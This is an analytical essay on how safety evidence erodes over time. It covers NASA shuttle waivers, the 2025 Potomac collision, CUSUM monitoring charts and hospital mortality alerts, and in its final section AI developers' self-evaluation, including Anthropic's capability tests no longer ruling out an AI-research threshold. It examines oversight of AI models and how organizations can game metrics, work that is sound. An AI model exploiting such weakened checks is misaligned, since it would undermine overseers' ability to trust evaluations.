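The themes were similar across industries. People under pressure to produce took shortcuts, often because the official procedure was badly designed. When no harm followed, they felt less at risk and took the shortcut again, and managers who benefited from the extra output had little reason to stop them. However, while production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, a fading sense of danger appeared in only three, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

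The evidence behind these themes is mostly retrospective or secondhand. Sedlar and colleagues report that 21 of the papers used secondary data and that seven of the rest were case studies. Going by their descriptions, 13 papers were conceptual and about 15 drew on accidents, other failures or legal claims. Only a handful looked at ordinary work. One author did all the coding, and nobody has tested the resulting model.

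The search also favored the theory because it picked up papers that already used the concept, so a study of a company where standards had held firm would probably not have appeared. The review is therefore better evidence that researchers in many sectors find the idea useful than that the same dynamics occur in every sector it covered, although Barkett and colleagues cite it as consistent evidence of the second claim.

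A more helpful exception is a study by Naweed and colleagues, who noticed a slide by watching train drivers at work and interviewing them, without needing a crash to reveal it. As Sedlar and colleagues describe the study, drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could run faster, and on some journeys they routinely drove the whole way under cautionary signals.

### What would count against a claim of normalization

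Sedlar and colleagues also describe work by Robin Dillon and others, who found that NASA reported fewer shuttle anomalies as it flew more missions before each of the two disasters. Dillon's team thought engineers had probably grown used to the anomalies rather than fixed them. But NASA would also have reported fewer anomalies if engineers had been fixing them, so the count alone cannot show which happened.

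The hardware can show whether engineers are solving a problem or getting used to it. If damage falls along with the reports, they are probably solving it, and the claim of normalization is wrong. Serious failures of the shuttle's main engines became much rarer as engineers traced their causes, which suggests real improvement. NASA's labels for foam loss also became milder, but about as much foam kept coming off, which points to normalization.

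To make the claim testable, a critic has to identify an earlier written standard and a later decision to accept something it ruled out, and show that no new evidence justified the change. People will argue most about the evidence, so it helps to ask whether the engineers' reason for accepting the anomaly could have been shown to be wrong, and what they did if it was.

Thiokol's limit on O-ring erosion was a real prediction, and the April 1985 flight proved it wrong. Thiokol narrowed the prediction instead of doubting it, and a critic could have recorded this that summer. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies' published safety policies.

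An accident does not by itself show that assurance had weakened, since an aircraft can crash for a reason its engineers had rightly considered negligible. Better evidence comes from people who described the weakening before they knew the outcome.

### What a review team told NASA in 2000

During *Columbia*'s launch in July 1999, a damaged wire short-circuited, and a pin came loose in a main engine and ruptured the nozzle. Inspectors then found damaged wiring in every shuttle. NASA grounded the fleet for repairs and asked Henry McDonald, the director of its Ames Research Center, to lead a review by experts from NASA, its contractors and the military. In *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* (2003), McDonald recalled that NASA wanted recommendations "without regard to cost" and that his team made more than 90 findings.

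Almost three years before *Columbia* was lost, NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) blamed part of the erosion of safety processes on "success-engendered safety optimism". Its main example was the engine pin. Engineers used such pins to plug damaged injectors, and pins had come out 19 times before without rupturing a nozzle. Enough flights with pinned injectors had gone well that people treated pinning as a standard repair, even without test-firing the engine afterward. The team told the program to guard against accepting risk "solely because of prior success".

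It also warned that staff could misjudge whether a problem was in-family, and that serious problems might then go unreported. In October 2002, managers treated foam much as the warning described.

But the team did not mention foam in its main conclusions. It listed the external tank among the systems it had not had time to examine in depth, and suggested that another independent group might need to look at them. Its most urgent advice concerned wiring. According to SpaceRef's *Recommendations* (2000), the team wanted NASA to measure how reliable visual inspections were, because inspectors might be finding fewer than 70% of wiring defects even in ideal conditions.

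An overseer could also have read the review as good news. In a statement published by SpaceNews, Joseph Rothenberg, who ran human space flight at NASA headquarters, said the review "fully endorsed" further shuttle flights once NASA had dealt with the team's immediate concerns. NASA set up another team to act on this and other reviews. Yet in 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the program still had the communication problems McDonald's team had described.

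Hindsight affects how people read the review today. The remarks about past success stand out among more than 90 findings because of the *Columbia* accident. If a short circuit had destroyed a shuttle instead, people would quote the advice about wiring.

Still, before the disaster, the team had described a general habit and given an example with a count. The 15 safe flights between its report and *Columbia*'s last mission did not prove the team wrong, because even at a risk of 1 in 50 per flight, there was a 74% chance that all 15 would return. A careful reader in 2000 could not have known that foam would destroy a shuttle, but she had good reason to ask who was going to examine the tank.

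### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flying down the Potomac River hit an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight, and the controller had approved "visual separation", in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye. The helicopter crew had probably never identified the right airplane.

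The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, collected data on earlier close encounters. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) covers 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024.

| Distance between an airliner and a helicopter | Number of events | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
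| Less than one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 13 a day |
| Less than 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | One every two weeks |

The larger number includes the smaller one. Many of these encounters may have been legal, because radar data cannot show whether a crew was keeping clear by eye. No one produced these figures until the collision prompted it. The radar records already existed, but the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely count them.

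The 85 closest passes were weak evidence of safety. With no collisions in 85 passes, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is 3.5% per pass. At 26 such passes a year, that would allow almost one collision a year. The real risk was probably much lower, because aircraft had shared this airspace for many years before 2021, but nobody could tell how much lower from the record of those three years.

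### Who had the data

| Organization | Information it had | Its view before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Radar tracks, controllers' reports, and alerts and pilot reports shared by airlines | Some risk near two groups of bridges |
| Army | No near-miss reports from the area, and no program for checking how its helicopters were flown | None recorded |
| PSA Airlines, which operated the jet | Its own pilots' reports and cockpit alerts | A complex airport, but no raised risk of hitting a helicopter |
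| Pilots' and controllers' unions | Seats on the committees that reviewed safety reports | No raised risk |

By one common measure, Washington looked safer than average. When two aircraft are on course to collide, an airliner's collision-avoidance system can tell its pilots to climb or descend. Between 2020 and 2025, pilots near the airport received 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system does not issue them below about 900 feet, and the Washington collision happened at 278 feet. An overseer who compared airports this way would have been reassured by a measure that left out the altitudes where the danger was greatest.

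The reports by pilots and controllers were more informative. In April 2024 an airline pilot who had flown about 300 feet above a helicopter asked for better separation from helicopters on the river. Another pilot, approaching the same runway as the jet in the 2025 collision, said that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing his airplane and then seemed to turn straight into its path. Both reports were in a public NASA database, which held only 33 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport since 1988, so a reader would have had to search for them.

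The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says that the FAA failed to act on recommendations from local controllers and from helicopter operators about known areas of conflict.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and for failing to review the route and the data regularly or act on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation. The investigators described a "gradual normalization" of visual separation as the main way to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower's heavy workload, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

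Parts of this can be checked without knowing about the collision. The FAA was supposed to review its helicopter routes but did not do so regularly. Helicopters had written altitude limits, and in the 13 months up to the collision, 260 of the 523 flights along that part of the route exceeded the limit at least once. An auditor could have found both of these clear departures from standards in 2024.

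It is harder to check whether the slide was gradual. Visual separation was an approved method, and the counts of close encounters are totals for whole periods, so they do not show whether reliance on it was growing. The counts are at least as consistent with a long-standing danger as with a worsening one.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) explains that visual separation had "repeatedly worked as expected", so the controller expected it to work again and was slower to notice that it was failing. Homendy adds that slowly developing conflicts are hard to recognize at night. The controller had about 20 seconds left when he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet.

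### The system that was supposed to work

The 2025 collision happened in air traffic control, the system Vaughan had chosen as her example of success. She had compared it with NASA to address the problem of selection, reasoning that if tight schedules and budgets were enough to cause disasters, air traffic control should have had them too. She did her fieldwork between 2000 and 2017 and published her conclusions before the collision.

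Vaughan found that air traffic controllers disagreed openly all the time. A controller who has no room for another aircraft says "unable", and the colleague who wanted to hand it over has to hold it in his own crowded airspace. They argue about it on the spot. Controllers also adapted national rules to local conditions.

The new control room near Boston had problems besides its layout. Controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, who moved in with Boston's in 2004, received Boston salaries before they could handle Boston's harder airspace. This caused resentment, and the first two to train on that airspace failed. A committee of managers, union representatives and controllers from both groups redivided the airspace so that the two groups shared some sectors and kept others to themselves. It also tied pay to the skill level each controller reached. The arrangement became a model for other combined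 facilities.

Washington's controllers could disagree too, and did. But they could not move a helicopter route, and the people who could move it did not act. This fits Vaughan's conclusion that controllers needed authority as well as a voice.

Two other facts fit it less well. The tower had enough staff that night for separate controllers to handle helicopters and airplanes. Homendy says the supervisor could have separated the two jobs but kept them combined, so some local authority went unused. Visual separation also helped controllers keep traffic moving through a badly designed airspace. In Boston, Vaughan admired controllers for making an awkward arrangement work, while the NTSB described something similar in Washington as normalization.

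Boston's controllers ran into their problems every day, but in Washington visual separation could succeed thousands of times and still depend on a pilot picking out the right lights in the dark. Vaughan's conclusion should therefore be limited, because open disagreement and local authority are good at correcting problems that cause daily trouble but much less reliable against rare ones.

The collision was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. A system that goes that long between disasters on this scale is mostly working, so the collision does not show that air traffic control was generally unsafe.

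### The warnings that came to nothing

None of these cases includes a count of the warnings that proved wrong, or of the anomalies that engineers were right to accept. Without those numbers, nobody can say how much attention a typical warning deserves.

Suppose an organization accepts 1,000 anomalies, of which 10 are dangerous. Its staff object to eight of the dangerous ones and to only a fifth of the harmless ones, which makes 198 false alarms. Of the 206 objections the manager receives, 96% are mistaken. Yet if one of the 10 dangerous anomalies causes an accident, investigators have an 80% chance of finding an objection that somebody ignored. The manager and the investigators can both be reasonable and still disagree about how clear the warning was.

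Stopping work for all 206 objections would be very expensive and can also do harm. Sedlar and colleagues point out that in medicine and firefighting, holding back can lead to deaths just as rash action can. People also start to ignore alarms when there are too many.

But a manager can investigate an objection without stopping everything. Suppose a check that takes little effort dismisses 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses one of the eight real dangers. The manager then has about 17 objections left, and seven of them are right. Photographs of *Columbia*'s wing would have been a check of this kind. Overseers therefore have good reason not to stop for every anomaly, but that is a poor reason not to investigate.

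In Washington, even the remedy would have caused fairly little disruption. In March 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA only to close one stretch of the helicopter route while airplanes were using the runway it crossed. It did not ask for a pause in helicopter flights after every one of the 15,214 encounters, which would have been absurd. Helicopters flew the part where the collision happened only 523 times in 13 months, or a little more than once a day. When airplanes were landing toward the north, about 7% of them used that runway. The FAA went further and removed that stretch from its charts.

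### What people could have known

SpaceRef published the shuttle review's recommendations in March 2000, and anyone who read the review then could have been confident that the program treated past success as proof of safety. Readers also knew that the review team had not examined the tank in depth. NASA's tank engineers could have added that foam loss violated the specification. None of them could have said when a foam strike would be fatal or reliably estimated the risk.

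In Washington, hardly anyone outside the FAA could have gathered all the evidence, because airlines saw mainly their own alerts and the Army had no reports from its pilots to examine. The FAA could have known by 2024 that airliners and helicopters were passing very close to each other about every two weeks, but it could not have predicted a collision in any given year.

A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit along the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to that runway, and less if it strayed toward the middle of the river. Yet most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed believed that staying at or below the limit would keep them clear of airliners. A reviewer could have calculated that clearance without any incident data, using a map, the published route and the angle of the approach, in any of the reviews that the FAA was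 required to hold.

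## How to detect a slow decline in evidence while it happens

A single calculation would have been enough to find the danger in Washington, because the helicopter route and the approach path did not change. To spot a gradual decline, an overseer needs repeated measurements and a rule for deciding when small changes add up to a problem. Factory engineers developed charts for this, and hospitals now use them too.

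### The cumulative sum chart

Suppose an overseer receives an updated safety case every quarter and works out what share of its claims she could check without the organization's help. The share starts at 90%, which she records as the standard. It then falls by one percentage point a quarter, perhaps because the organization stops sending raw data with some of its results.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds these shortfalls together. If d(t) is the shortfall from the standard in quarter t, the running total is

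S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + d(t) − k)

and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, h. She subtracts the allowance k every quarter so that trivial shortfalls do not build up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best value of k as half the shift she wants to catch, so k = 1 suits a shift of two points. If the total would fall below zero, she sets it to zero. Years of good results therefore earn the organization no credit against a later decline.

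With k = 1 and h = 8, her choice of baseline decides whether she ever hears an alarm:

| Quarter | Share she can check | Shortfall from 90% | S with a fixed baseline | Shortfall from last quarter | S with a moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 87% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 86% | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 85% | 5 | 10 (alarm) | 1 | 0 |

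With the fixed baseline, the alarm sounds in the fifth quarter, when she can still check 85% of the claims. If she resets the baseline each quarter, the shortfall is always one point and the allowance cancels it, so S would still be zero even when she could check none of the claims.

A smaller allowance would help the moving chart only a little. With k = 0.5, it would signal in the 17th quarter, at 73%, while the fixed chart would still signal in the fifth. With the fixed chart, she also doesn't have to notice a slow change by eye, which people in the experiments on gradual change often failed to do.

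### False alarms and delay

The measured share goes up and down by chance. If the true share stays at 90% and she estimates it from 100 random claims each quarter, her estimate will typically be about three points off. Sooner or later, a run of low estimates will push S over the limit even though the true share hasn't fallen. She can make these false alarms rarer by raising the limit, but then she will also take longer to detect a real decline.

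| Alarm limit h | When the alarm sounds in the steady decline | Average time between false alarms if the share stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Quarter 4, at 86% | About 3 years |
| 8 | Quarter 5, at 85% | About 10 years |
| 16 | Quarter 7, at 83% | About 75 years |

The last column is approximate, and the middle column ignores chance variation. Even so, raising the limit from 4 to 16 is worthwhile, because it makes false alarms about 25 times as rare and delays the real alarm by only three quarters.

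Mathematicians have proved something similar for sudden changes. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between them. Going from one false alarm a year to one a decade therefore adds about as much delay as going from one a decade to one a century. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, and with normally distributed data, halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the delay.

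Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of noisy data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see on a graph. The alarm sounded 60 observations after the change when the limit was 2, but lowering the limit to 1 caused a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations is one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second, but 15 years for an overseer who receives quarterly reports. She should therefore collect data more often than she holds formal reviews, or accept that she will catch only larger changes.

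### Alarms in English hospitals

Since 2007 a unit at Imperial College London has used CUSUM charts to look for unusually high death rates in English hospitals. Each chart covers one condition or procedure at one hospital trust, a body that runs one or more hospitals. It compares deaths with the number expected from the patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics. When a chart crosses its limit, the unit tells the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, and usually writes to the trust. An early alert helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital, and a series of inquiries into severe failings in emergency care followed.

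The unit set the limits so that each chart had only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. But it monitored 122 conditions and procedures at 135 trusts, or 16,470 charts in all, so it could expect about 16 false alarms a year. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) calculated that up to 19% of the 255 alerts between 2011 and 2013 might have been due to chance. An overseer who watches many measures therefore needs a stricter limit for each than she would if she watched only one.

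*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined the regulator's files on 204 alerts, of which the regulator had pursued 154. In 69% of the pursued cases, the trusts found care that they could improve, and in 25% they thought that failings might have affected what happened to patients. However, the trusts reviewed their own work. The study also had no comparison group, and a review of patients' notes might find something to improve at almost any hospital.

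The trusts also found problems with how staff had coded patients' records in half of the cases, and in 22 of the 154 they blamed coding alone. A chart meant to detect bad care can therefore also reveal bad data. This is useful to an overseer, provided she doesn't dismiss the alert once someone shows that the records were wrong, because bad records can hide deaths as easily as exaggerate them.

It is less clear that the alerts saved lives. Cecil and colleagues found that the risk of death, adjusted for the mix of patients, fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. But the letters took at least 13 weeks to go out, and by then average deaths per chart had already dropped from 3.77 a month in the three months up to the alert to 2.49 in the next three. Most of the improvement therefore came before the trusts heard from Imperial. Some trusts may have noticed the deaths themselves. Alerts also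 occur when a trust's deaths are unusually high, so the next few months would probably look better even if nobody did anything.

### When the baseline should move

The number of people who visit a clinic with fever rises every winter, so a fixed standard would be a poor guide to how many to expect. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, studied a US system that compared each day's count with the average of seven recent days. The system left the two days just before the day being checked out of the average, because an outbreak might already have started by then and raised it.

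Tokars and colleagues tested a detection system by adding artificial cases to real records from military clinics. A 28-day baseline and three other changes raised the share of these additions that the system caught from 40.6% to 82.0%, with no more alerts than before. But they tested only jumps that lasted one day. A slow rise over several months would also raise the 28-day average used as the baseline.

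Health officials use a moving baseline because there is no set number of fevers to expect. An overseer who judges an organization against a written standard cannot justify a moving baseline for that reason.

Fixed baselines have a weakness too, because the conditions they assume can change. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, found that a change in the mix of high-risk and low-risk patients can considerably alter the number of false alarms. An overseer may similarly have to revise her standard if the organization starts making a different kind of claim. She should then record the reason and keep the old chart running beside the new one, to see how much of any apparent improvement came from the revision.

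### What to measure

Death rates measure performance, so an overseer worried about evidence has to track other measures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to build feedback into its procedures to learn whether its safety methods "are weakening over time", and the Board's report contains several figures that could have served this purpose.

One sign of a slow decline in evidence is the age of waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had 4,222 items in its most critical categories, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and that 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers, over 1,100, had gone unreviewed for ten years, so NASA was accepting potentially fatal failures on evidence that was at least a decade old. The age of the waivers is more informative than their number, because NASA granted a waiver whenever it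 could not redesign or replace such an item.

If the overseer sets a target for the age of waivers, people can meet it by changing the review date without looking at the evidence, or by rewriting the requirement so that they no longer need a waiver. She should therefore count only reviews that cite something new, and treat every rewritten requirement as a waiver until someone justifies the change.

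She can also list the limits that the organization has relaxed and note which new test, if any, supported each change. The Board compared NASA's past flight experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger departure from the design. This list is hard to keep because people can relax a limit by changing a label. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them in-flight anomalies. A chart of the database would have shown fewer strikes whenever managers chose a milder label, so counting pieces of missing foam would have been safer.

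An organization can also game the share of its claims that an overseer can check. Suppose it makes 100 claims, and she can check 80 of them. If it splits 20 of the checkable claims into six smaller ones each, it now makes 200 claims, of which she can check 180. The share has risen from 80% to 90%, but she still can't check the same 20 claims. She could prevent this by fixing the list of claims in advance.

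### Fifty-nine reports

Outsiders may be able to check a claim that nobody has checked. A stronger measure is the share of conclusions that hold up when outsiders redo the work, and a fairly small random sample is enough to estimate it.

If 5% of all reports were wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen reports would all be right is 0.95^59, or 4.9%. So if outsiders redo the work behind 59 randomly chosen reports and find no errors, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all reports are wrong. This is the no-failure bound for safe flights, solved for the number of checks instead of the failure rate. The calculation applies to any large batch of reports, including those written by AI agents.

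The test is demanding, because an organization with errors in only 1% of its reports would still have a 45% chance of at least one error among the 59. The overseer could tolerate one error, but then she would need to check 93 reports, and she has to decide this before she starts. If she checks 59, finds an error and only then extends the sample to 93, a batch with 5% errors will pass 7.5% of the time, so her test is weaker than she thinks.

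It matters more that staff don't know the sample in advance. If 10% of the reports are wrong, a random sample of 59 has only a 0.2% chance of containing no errors. But if staff learn a week ahead which reports she has picked and fix nine out of ten of the errors in them, the chance rises to 55%, even though the other reports are as bad as before.

### Planted errors

The figure of 59 also holds only if the outsiders find every error. If they miss half of them, 59 clean reports show only that the error rate is below about 10%.

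An overseer can measure how much checkers miss by planting errors. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If she plants 20 errors and the checkers catch 16, they detect around 80% of errors, although with so few planted the true rate could be from 56% to 94%. If they also found eight genuine errors in the same reports, there were probably about ten, and they missed two. In 2000, the shuttle review team asked how many wiring defects NASA's inspectors were missing, and NASA could have used this method to find out.

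The estimate's accuracy depends on which errors she plants. If she plants only arithmetic mistakes, she will learn little about whether the checkers would question an assumption, such as Thiokol's belief that the secondary O-ring would seal. Checkers may also learn to recognize her errors or warn one another that a test is under way. She has to keep a list of the planted errors so that she can remove them all before anybody relies on the report.

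### The independent technical authority

Measurements are of little use if the people who receive an alarm also have a schedule to meet. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, and only it could grant waivers from technical standards. Under this arrangement, shuttle managers could not have downgraded the foam loss of October 2002 on their own.

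NASA first gave these powers to selected senior engineers, called warrant holders, and paid for their work from a central pool. The following year, after a single shuttle flight, a new administrator began moving the authority into the ordinary engineering departments at NASA's centers. Program managers still could not change the requirements for safe operation, but NASA had hardly had time to see whether the separate arrangement worked.

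*Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, an NPR story (Kestenbaum, 2005), said that an independent panel had judged 12 of 15 recommended safety improvements at NASA complete, but that some of its members complained in an appendix of "smugness substituting for knowledge". The shuttle *Discovery* had just lost a large piece of foam during its launch, and NASA waited almost a year before flying again.

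The shuttle made 22 flights after the *Columbia* accident without losing another crew. That is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at a risk of 1 in 50 per flight, there would have been a 64% chance that all 22 returned. NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so it would be hard to credit any improvement to the technical authority in particular.

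### Naval reactors

The Board took the idea of a separate authority largely from the US Navy. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the no-failure bound, its risk was probably below about 1 in 1,800 per reactor per year. This record is far stronger evidence of safety than any run of shuttle flights.

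Several of its practices make it hard for the baseline to move unnoticed. It records the reason for every technical requirement, so a newcomer can find out why a limit exists before agreeing to relax it. Its director serves for at least eight years. Contractors must put their recommendations in formal written reports, which other experts review. In the Navy's related program for preventing flooding in submarines, managers cannot change a requirement without approval from both the body responsible for it and the body that checks compliance.

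The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that rockets are ready before the US Air Force launches them. It has laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff, so it can run its own analyses when it doubts a contractor's. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

That comparison is the nearest thing to a measured effect, but it has problems. The figures came from a briefing at a forum held by the Aerospace Corporation itself. The Board did not say how many launches the figures covered, or whether the two groups used similar rockets. If commercial companies flew more new designs, they would have had more failures even with the same checks. The Board also picked all three organizations because they had done well, and did not look for similarly structured organizations that had done badly.

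NASA may also have been unable to copy the Navy. A commentary in SpaceNews argues that NASA would never have given up its broad research and industrial abilities to concentrate on the kind of safety expertise that developed around nuclear submarines. Naval Reactors operates many similar machines for decades, whereas the shuttle fleet never had more than four orbiters at a time, and each flight put an orbiter under extreme stress. NASA could still have written down the reasons for its requirements without becoming like the nuclear Navy.

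### Written dissent

Naval Reactors encourages minority opinions. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers there have to examine it critically themselves. Shuttle managers, by contrast, tended to take the absence of objections as good news.

NASA had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns, but the Board's interviews showed that dissenting views still had trouble reaching the top of the agency. Members of the team that analyzed the foam strike said they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. So a channel for dissent is not enough. An objection stands out less when every reviewer is asked for written reasons, whether they agree or not, and a decision-maker who must reply in writing cannot easily overlook it.

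Writing also exposes weak arguments. The Board reprinted a slide from the foam briefing whose title described test data as indicating "conservatism". Small text fragments at the bottom gave the volume of a foam ramp as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches for the test pieces. An engineer who had to explain in full sentences why the tests were relevant would have had trouble avoiding that comparison.

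The Board offered no evidence on how much written dissent reduces accidents by itself, because the Navy combined it with many other practices. Required dissent can become routine, with reviewers copying last year's reasons or objecting to everything to protect themselves. An overseer can check for this by counting how often an objection led to a new test or a changed decision.

### Stopping rules

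In statistics, Xie and colleagues define a "stopping time" as a rule for when to stop that depends only on the observations made so far. The decision to stop at observation 50, for example, can depend only on the first 50 observations. Because the rule doesn't rely on hindsight, it is a useful model for an overseer. She and the organization can agree in advance which result would halt the work, such as an alarm on the chart or more than one error in 93 reports.

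A rule of this kind would have changed the argument the night before the *Challenger* launch. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a temperature limit at the last minute, and he was right about the timing. If Thiokol and NASA had agreed on a limit after the cold flight a year earlier, the managers who wanted to launch would have had to justify an exception.

But NASA also had a stopping rule for the boosters, the launch constraint of July 1985, and Mulloy waived it before every flight. The hospital alerts, which also depend on limits set in advance, show that such rules can start investigations, but not that organizations will stop work when a rule requires it. For work to stop, somebody outside the program has to control the exceptions, as the Board intended its technical authority to do.

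### When the overseer relaxes the alarm

An overseer can also undermine a good chart by not pursuing its alerts. Cecil and colleagues found that the hospital regulator pursued only 44% of alerts from trusts that had already had one for the same condition within a year, compared with 79% of other alerts. The regulator may have had good reasons, since it might still have been dealing with the first alert, and trusts with repeated alerts were less likely to report problems with care. But a second alert might also have meant that the trust's response to the first had failed. In 62% of the 204 cases, the researchers found no record of why the regulator had pursued or dropped the alert.

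Imperial also withheld some kinds of alert, including those for a common heart procedure, after hospitals questioned the coding of the data. This was reasonable if the data were bad, but it left the procedure without an alert. A cautious overseer would record each alert she switched off, with a date for switching it back on, as she would expect an organization to do with a waiver.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) predicted that NASA's energy after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time". It recommended that NASA report to Congress every year on its progress in setting up the technical authority and making its other organizational changes. The reports would keep attention on the changes, but Congress would again be judging NASA by what NASA told it, so it would need someone to check a sample of the reports.

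The most natural way to relax an alarm is to accept an explanation for it and reset the chart. If the alarm sounds at 85%, the organization might explain that some of its tests have become too expensive. The overseer agrees, adopts 85% as the new standard and resets the total to zero. If the decline continues, the next alarms sound at 80% and 75%. She has responded to every alarm and has a plausible explanation on file for each. If she had also kept the original chart running, its total would by then be 105, against a limit of 8.

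## How AI developers have judged evidence about their own models

AI companies mostly write their own safety policies, test their models against those policies and report the results. In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues argued that this makes the companies prone to normalization of deviance, because four conditions that preceded earlier disasters are already present. Companies are racing to release models. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on releases. And the companies run the evaluations that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the FAA.

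These conditions make normalization more likely, but they don't show that it has happened. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, because they think the full record of normalization exists only after a failure. They also concede that AI developers talk about their risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. When safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its policy, it may be a sign of normalization, or of a company learning under difficult conditions.

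### A test that uses policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose a test, which they have not yet run, for whether a company changing its safety policy is learning or normalizing deviance. They would go through successive versions of each company's policy and record what changed and when. A company that is learning should revise its policy after it gets new information about safety, and its danger thresholds should become stricter or more precise. Where deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release of a new model. The wording should also become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more entrenched.

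Timing alone would be weak evidence that a rival's model release prompted a policy revision. If rivals release a dozen important models a year at random times, there is a 63% chance that at least one came out in the 30 days before any given revision, even if the releases had no influence on it. A company's own new model is also ambiguous, because it is both a competitive event and a source of safety information.

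Whether a change tightens or relaxes a limit is more informative, but a company can have good reasons to relax one, so its stated reasons matter too.

### Tests that new models pass

A test of dangerous abilities can reassure an overseer only while models fail it. A model that can't do an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't do the hard version. Once every new model passes the easy version, the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

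This happened to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes the old threshold as the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

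Anthropic reports its tests in system cards, which it publishes with new models. In one test, the model had to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic thought a fourfold speedup would take an expert four to eight hours, and it no longer treated the test as reassuring once a model reached that level. Anthropic also asked some of its staff whether the model could do a junior researcher's job.

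| Model | Average speedup (threshold: 4) | Staff surveyed | Staff who thought it could replace a junior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 16.5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 52 | 18 | 1 |

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold and that its conclusion rested mainly on the staff survey. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the evidence changed from a measurement with a preset limit to the opinions of 16 employees, while the official conclusion stayed the same.

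Those opinions are useful because people who use a model all day may understand its weaknesses better than anyone who sees only its score on an artificial task. But the samples were small. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed with them, by the same no-failure bound that applies to safe flights. The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging, and Anthropic did not always ask the same question. For Opus 4.6, it asked whether the model could become a replacement within three months, given better supporting software. For Mythos Preview, one respondent thought the model was already a replacement, and four gave it an even chance of becoming one within three months.

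Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents, as happened with Opus 4.6. People sometimes misread survey questions, so the follow-up was reasonable. But questioning only the people who gave the alarming answer can lower the count and never raise it. Outsiders also can't check a conversation between colleagues, whereas they could rerun a speed test if they had access to the model.

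Anthropic did not simply ignore a limit, because it had described the thresholds on its tests as early proxies. Passing them did not mean that a model could replace a researcher. When Opus 4.5 came close to the policy's threshold, Anthropic also promised to publish a report on sabotage risk with each more capable frontier model, instead of waiting until it was sure that one had crossed the threshold.

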